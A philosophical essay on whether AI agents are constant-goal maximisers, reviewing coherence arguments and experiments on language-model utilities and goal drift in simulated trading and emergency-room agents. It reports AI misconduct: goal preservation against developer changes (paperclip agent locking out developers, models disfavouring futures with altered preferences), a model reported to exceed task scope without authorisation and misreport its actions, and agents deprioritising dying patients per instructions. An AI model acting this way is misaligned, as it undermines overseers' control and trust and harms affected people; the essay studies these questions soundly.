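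An agent can be very good at means-end reasoning without having an outermost goal for which it plans everything else. People pursue many goals skilfully, and sometimes use the same intelligence to reconsider them. We might therefore be able to build a system that plans a factory very well when someone gives it that task, but has no such goal.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that, with few exceptions, how intelligent an agent is puts no limit in principle on what its final goals can be. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. A brilliant paperclip maximiser is therefore possible, but the thesis doesn't imply that brilliant agents will have a single, unchanging final goal. Bostrom also allows that an agent might be highly intelligent in this sense and still lack some other ability that full rationality requires. Someone who thinks we can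 reason about final ends could accept the thesis and identify the missing ability as ends-rationality.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues criticise the model on other grounds in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a rational agent need not satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They question completeness, among other axioms. An agent might have no settled preference between 100 clips and a mixture of 5 clips and 100 staples, like the person whose two avatars disagreed about money and company. It could then let the developers change its objective without acting against its preferences, although it would still refuse an offer that was worse in both respects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards appropriate to their social roles, such as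 that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of maximising the satisfaction of someone's preferences.

In *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems* (2025), Willem Fourie applies Aristotle's view that makers impose ends on artefacts, whereas living things have ends of their own. On this view, the paperclip maximiser's objective belongs primarily to its developers, and if it is a bad one, they are the ones who reasoned badly. But Fourie also argues that an artefact's materials and construction can produce effects its makers never intended. An agent that locks its developers out is just as much of a problem whether or not making clips is its own end.

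The best argument for the maximiser model is that agents with other structures have reasons to become more like maximisers. This doesn't require an AI system to contain a utility function written out in code. Grace (2021) defends a version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, against Rohin Shah's objection that almost any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function. Grace replies that an agent which already cares somewhat about outcomes will do worse by its own standards if its preferences conflict, and so has a reason to remove the conflicts.

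The argument extends to objectives that change over time. Suppose an agent wants clips one day and staples the next, and each refit of its machine uses up wire that would have made 10 of either. After two refits, it has the machine it started with and enough wire for 20 fewer products. Whichever objective it has today, it might do better by settling on a constant compromise that values both. If the agent can foresee this and modify itself, it has a reason to keep its objective constant, even though nobody designed it that way. A commenter on the timing argument adds that people are roughly like this, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that aren't. The commenter also knows of no satisfactory formal model of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. A model that scores each moment by the agent's goal at that moment describes Everitt and colleagues'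 hedonistic agent.

This is a good reason to expect capable agents to avoid pointless reversals, but a weaker reason to expect them to resist every change of objective. An agent that switches between clips and staples gains nothing, but one that changes its objective after finding a flaw in it may expect to judge better afterwards. Such an agent might want its future self to be free to revise its objective too, just as an open-minded person doesn't try to ensure that she will hold today's opinions in ten years.

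The defender can describe this agent as a maximiser too, with the constant objective of doing whatever it would endorse after good reflection. That description may be correct, but it no longer supports the prediction that made the model alarming. We could predict that the paperclip maximiser would lock out its developers because we knew it valued only paperclips. To predict how this agent would respond to the offer of a new objective, we would also need to know what it counts as good reflection and whether it thinks the developers' reasons meet that standard.

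## What has been measured about the ends of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by buying shares or editing files. Its developers give it standing instructions in a *system prompt*, and its training also gives it tendencies not covered by any instruction. Nobody writes a utility function into it, so we need experiments to find out whether it resembles the paperclip maximiser.

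### What each description predicts

Suppose a system prompt tells an agent to manage a portfolio for profit. The agent might then learn of a broker's fee, which is a new cost, or a new fund, which is a new option. It might also learn that the best-performing company in the portfolio is poisoning a town's water, which is a reason against the task itself. Three descriptions of the agent predict different responses.

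| Description of the agent | New cost | New option | Reason against the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximises a constant utility function | It weighs the fee at the same rate in every setting | It buys the fund if the fund has more utility | It changes course only if its utilities already counted the harm |
| It pursues whatever end its instructions set | It weighs the fee against profit | It buys the fund if the fund is more profitable | It carries on until its instructions change |
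| It has no stable end | Its response varies with wording and with what it did earlier | Its response varies in the same way | It may drop the task, but it may also do so without a reason |

A utility function could count only obedience, and then the first two descriptions would make the same predictions. For their predictions to differ, the constant function has to be about outcomes such as money or human lives.

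None of the three describes an agent that revises its end for a reason. Such an agent would stop pursuing profit after reading about the water, but not after reading an irrelevant message of the same length. It would resume pursuing profit if the report turned out to be false and it had no other objection. An agent whose end merely drifts would not show this pattern.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

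In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

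The same question could get different answers, so they recorded how often a model chose x over y. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 0.79.

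The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, meaning those with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x.

Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility directly from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. In one such case, one outcome was a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and the others were victories by particular candidates.

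Some results suggest that models value ordinary ends for what they lead to. In 20 small scenarios, larger models valued a starting point roughly according to how likely it was to end well. The fit was much worse when Mazeika and colleagues assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The medical student also wanted to be a doctor for what it would lead to. But she changed her mind after a bad week, and this experiment didn't test how models respond to bad news.

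These results count against the view that large models answer such questions at random. They provide less support for a constant utility function, since Scrooge's preferences could also fit a utility function on any given day. One of the paper's findings is evidence against a constant function. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, $1,000 now or a different sum later, its choices closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which a sum t months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt. Suppose k is 0.1. Then $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,500 is worth about $536 and the $1,000 about $455, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,500. A model that applied this curve afresh every month would plan to wait for the larger sum but switch to the smaller one when it became available, much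 as Hortense changed her mind about her operation.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower the more strongly they held the preference, as the argument for goal preservation would predict. The questions concerned hypothetical changes, and Mazeika and colleagues say the answers don't show present models resisting actual ones.

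### Changes of order, setting and degree

If a model's utilities are real, they should stay much the same when questions about the same outcomes are presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities were closely correlated across these versions, and so were GPT-4o mini's.

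The order of the options sometimes affected the answer. GPT-4o answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 came first, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and counting this as a 50–50 preference improves the fit. But the model might have no settled preference, like the person whose avatars disagreed about money and company. An indifferent chooser should switch to the money if the sum goes up by even a few dollars, while one with no settled preference might keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums.

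Changing the task around the question has a much larger effect. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked some questions on their own, and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the *exchange rates* (how much of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another) changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treats three lives in one region as equal to one life in another, a change of this size would raise the three to about 7.4 or lower it to about 1.2. Given a choice between saving five people in the first region and one in the second, the model would save the five at a rate of three, but the one at a rate of 7.4.

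A maximiser with constant utilities shouldn't choose differently in different settings. The setting may change the question, since a model drafting a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would choose. If so, it is harder to tell which answers express the model's own utilities. Asking the question without a setting isn't obviously the right approach, because Trhlik and colleagues found that this produces a distinct set of judgements instead of an average of the others. In a separate test, the models ranked 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, and 37% of the comparisons between two settings showed a significant difference. The most capable of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest was the least sensitive.

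In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of the earlier outcomes into series of seven versions, each better than the last in one respect. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose an improved version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses the original. They counted a series as coherent against an alternative only if the model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell from one version to the next.

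| Model | Coherent without reasoning | Coherent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one with or without it. The test is strict because each rate comes from 20 answers and a single different answer can make a ladder fail, but it also passes a model that always rejects the ladder, however good the outcome becomes. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model makes a bad choice. They do show that utilities can fit one set of choices well and still be a poor guide to slightly different ones, and we need that guidance when a new cost or benefit turns up.

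Time preferences seem even less stable. *Utility Engineering* excluded models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looked for the sums at which Alibaba's Qwen3 models switch between an earlier and a later payment, and found no stable preference function.

It is also unclear how much these preferences influence what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These are still only stated choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these predicted 94.4% of the models' remaining choices on average. An expected-utility maximiser would produce better work, if it could, when that would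 bring about an outcome it ranked highly, but the models didn't.

### A trading agent with a competing goal

In these experiments, nobody gave the models an end to pursue. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund and used the system prompt to give the agent one of two ends, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The shares fell into two groups, so no purchase served both ends. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell.

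In one experiment, the agent was shown news stories and emails over 30 steps that contained arguments for switching to the other goal, but no orders to do so. Arike and colleagues measured *goal drift* as the share of the budget that the agent spent on the right group without pressure, minus the share it spent there under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

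When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, moved furthest from profit. A stronger prompt, which described profit as the agent's only goal and included an instruction to ignore emissions completely, nearly eliminated the drift.

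This score only counts purchases, so it can't distinguish an end that drifts from one revised for a reason. Some of the messages contained real considerations, such as the needs of people who depend on a pension fund, and messages that appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked better than blunt demands. An agent might have read the short prompt as leaving room for such considerations, as a human manager might, and the longer prompt as ruling them out. That would fit the second description in the table and explain why the more capable models responded most to the difference between the prompts. An experimenter could test whether the agent was responding to reasons by sending it a retraction of the emails and seeing whether it returned to its original goal.

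Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model withdraws a plan. The agent's long-term goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit, for example until the fund held $5 billion. It had to look up the fund's value itself and switch to minimising emissions once the fund passed the threshold. Passing the threshold is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the agent's only reason for holding profitable but polluting shares.

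Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, although in the hardest runs it kept a few shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All the models were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones. In the runs without hostile messages, the agent was given no reason to prefer profit once the threshold had passed, so failures in those runs were drift.

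Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that the models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their own record, such as buying profitable shares, even though the record itself is no reason to continue. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

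### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models released up to late 2025. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal of profit for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

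In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched at once, as expected of an agent that follows its instructions rather than one with a constant desire for profit. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was good at switching.

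Qwen3 failed to switch away from profit when its record contained profitable trades, but it was also one of the models that abandoned profit after inheriting GPT-4o mini's run, which contained the opposite. A tendency to continue the record explains both results, whereas a constant utility function for profit explains only the first. The failure to switch therefore does not by itself show that profit was a fixed end for Qwen3.

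The results don't fit a simple picture of instruction-following either. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user immediately asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini obeyed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had followed the rewritten system prompt without difficulty. They may give more weight to the latest request. The description "whatever end its instructions set" is incomplete until we know which instructions a model follows when they conflict.

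Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, which tests more directly how an agent treats a reason against its task. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure came from administrators' messages and from patients dying. A critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and so about a one in three chance of surviving a five-step wait. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash without it did so less reliably.

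Here a low drift score is hardly a sign of good practical reasoning. The fact that sicker patients are dying in the queue should defeat an instruction to treat insured patients first, if any consideration should. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that moves the sicker patients forward for this reason from one that reorders the queue by mistake. Most of these models keep to an end they have been given despite a strong reason against it, but the results don't show whether the exceptions were responding to that reason.

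### Acting without authorisation

When the next step towards finishing a task is one that nobody has authorised, the lack of authorisation should defeat an agent's argument "this would complete the task, so do it". In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stop in such cases. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests it tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model had also become less likely to leave difficult work unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

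The model could have gone ahead without having a fixed objective of finishing the task. Suppose that finishing is worth 10, stopping to ask is worth 7 because of the delay, and acting without authorisation subtracts 20. Going ahead is better only if the probability that the step is unauthorised is below 0.15. An agent with these utilities might go ahead because it misread its instructions and put that probability at 0.05. Another might know that the step was unauthorised but subtract only 2 for it. A third might not weigh outcomes, and continue because its training had rewarded getting past obstacles and it treated the need for permission as one.

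The public reports don't settle which of these explanations is right. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway. This makes misreading an unlikely explanation of those cases. But a model could notice a defeater and override it either because it gives little weight to obedience or because it has a habit of carrying on. To show that the objective was fixed, a tester would need to find the model pursuing the same outcome after its instructions had changed, and across different tasks and wordings.

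### Dispositions and defeaters

Millgram thinks we shouldn't describe trained networks in terms of defeaters for rules of inference. A programmer can say what an online form will do and why, but the developers of a trained network often can't predict or explain its output in a particular case. He thinks we should instead talk about the network's dispositions, meaning how it tends to respond, and about whether its sensibility matches ours. He recalls Wittgenstein's pupil, who learns to count in twos, gets to 1,000 correctly and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is continuing in the same way. A network might similarly agree with us on every familiar case and diverge on a new one.

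Much of the evidence supports him. Qwen3 pursued profit after profitable trades and abandoned it after someone else's mistakes. Nobody would have found a rule for this in the model, but a disposition to continue the record describes its behaviour well. Exchange rates that change between a news article and a video script look more like a sensibility than a set of premises.

However, a defeater doesn't have to be part of a mechanism. The traveller to Zurich had no list of exceptions in her head, and her positive test still defeated her argument for flying. We can test whether an agent is disposed to withdraw a plan that has lost its support, as the $5 billion threshold shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this disposition to a high degree, and GPT-4o mini largely lacked it. To describe that difference, we have to say what the agents had a reason to do once the fund passed the threshold.

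The effects of written reasoning also suggest that inference has some role in these systems. Writing out their reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' choices more coherent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted its new goal reliably only when it reasoned first. But written reasoning didn't make the Gemini models follow the system prompt more closely, and GPT-6 Astra could write down a good reason to stop and then carry on. Millgram is probably right that dispositions are the better guide to what a network will do next, but we still need the idea of a defeater to say that GPT-6 Astra should have stopped.
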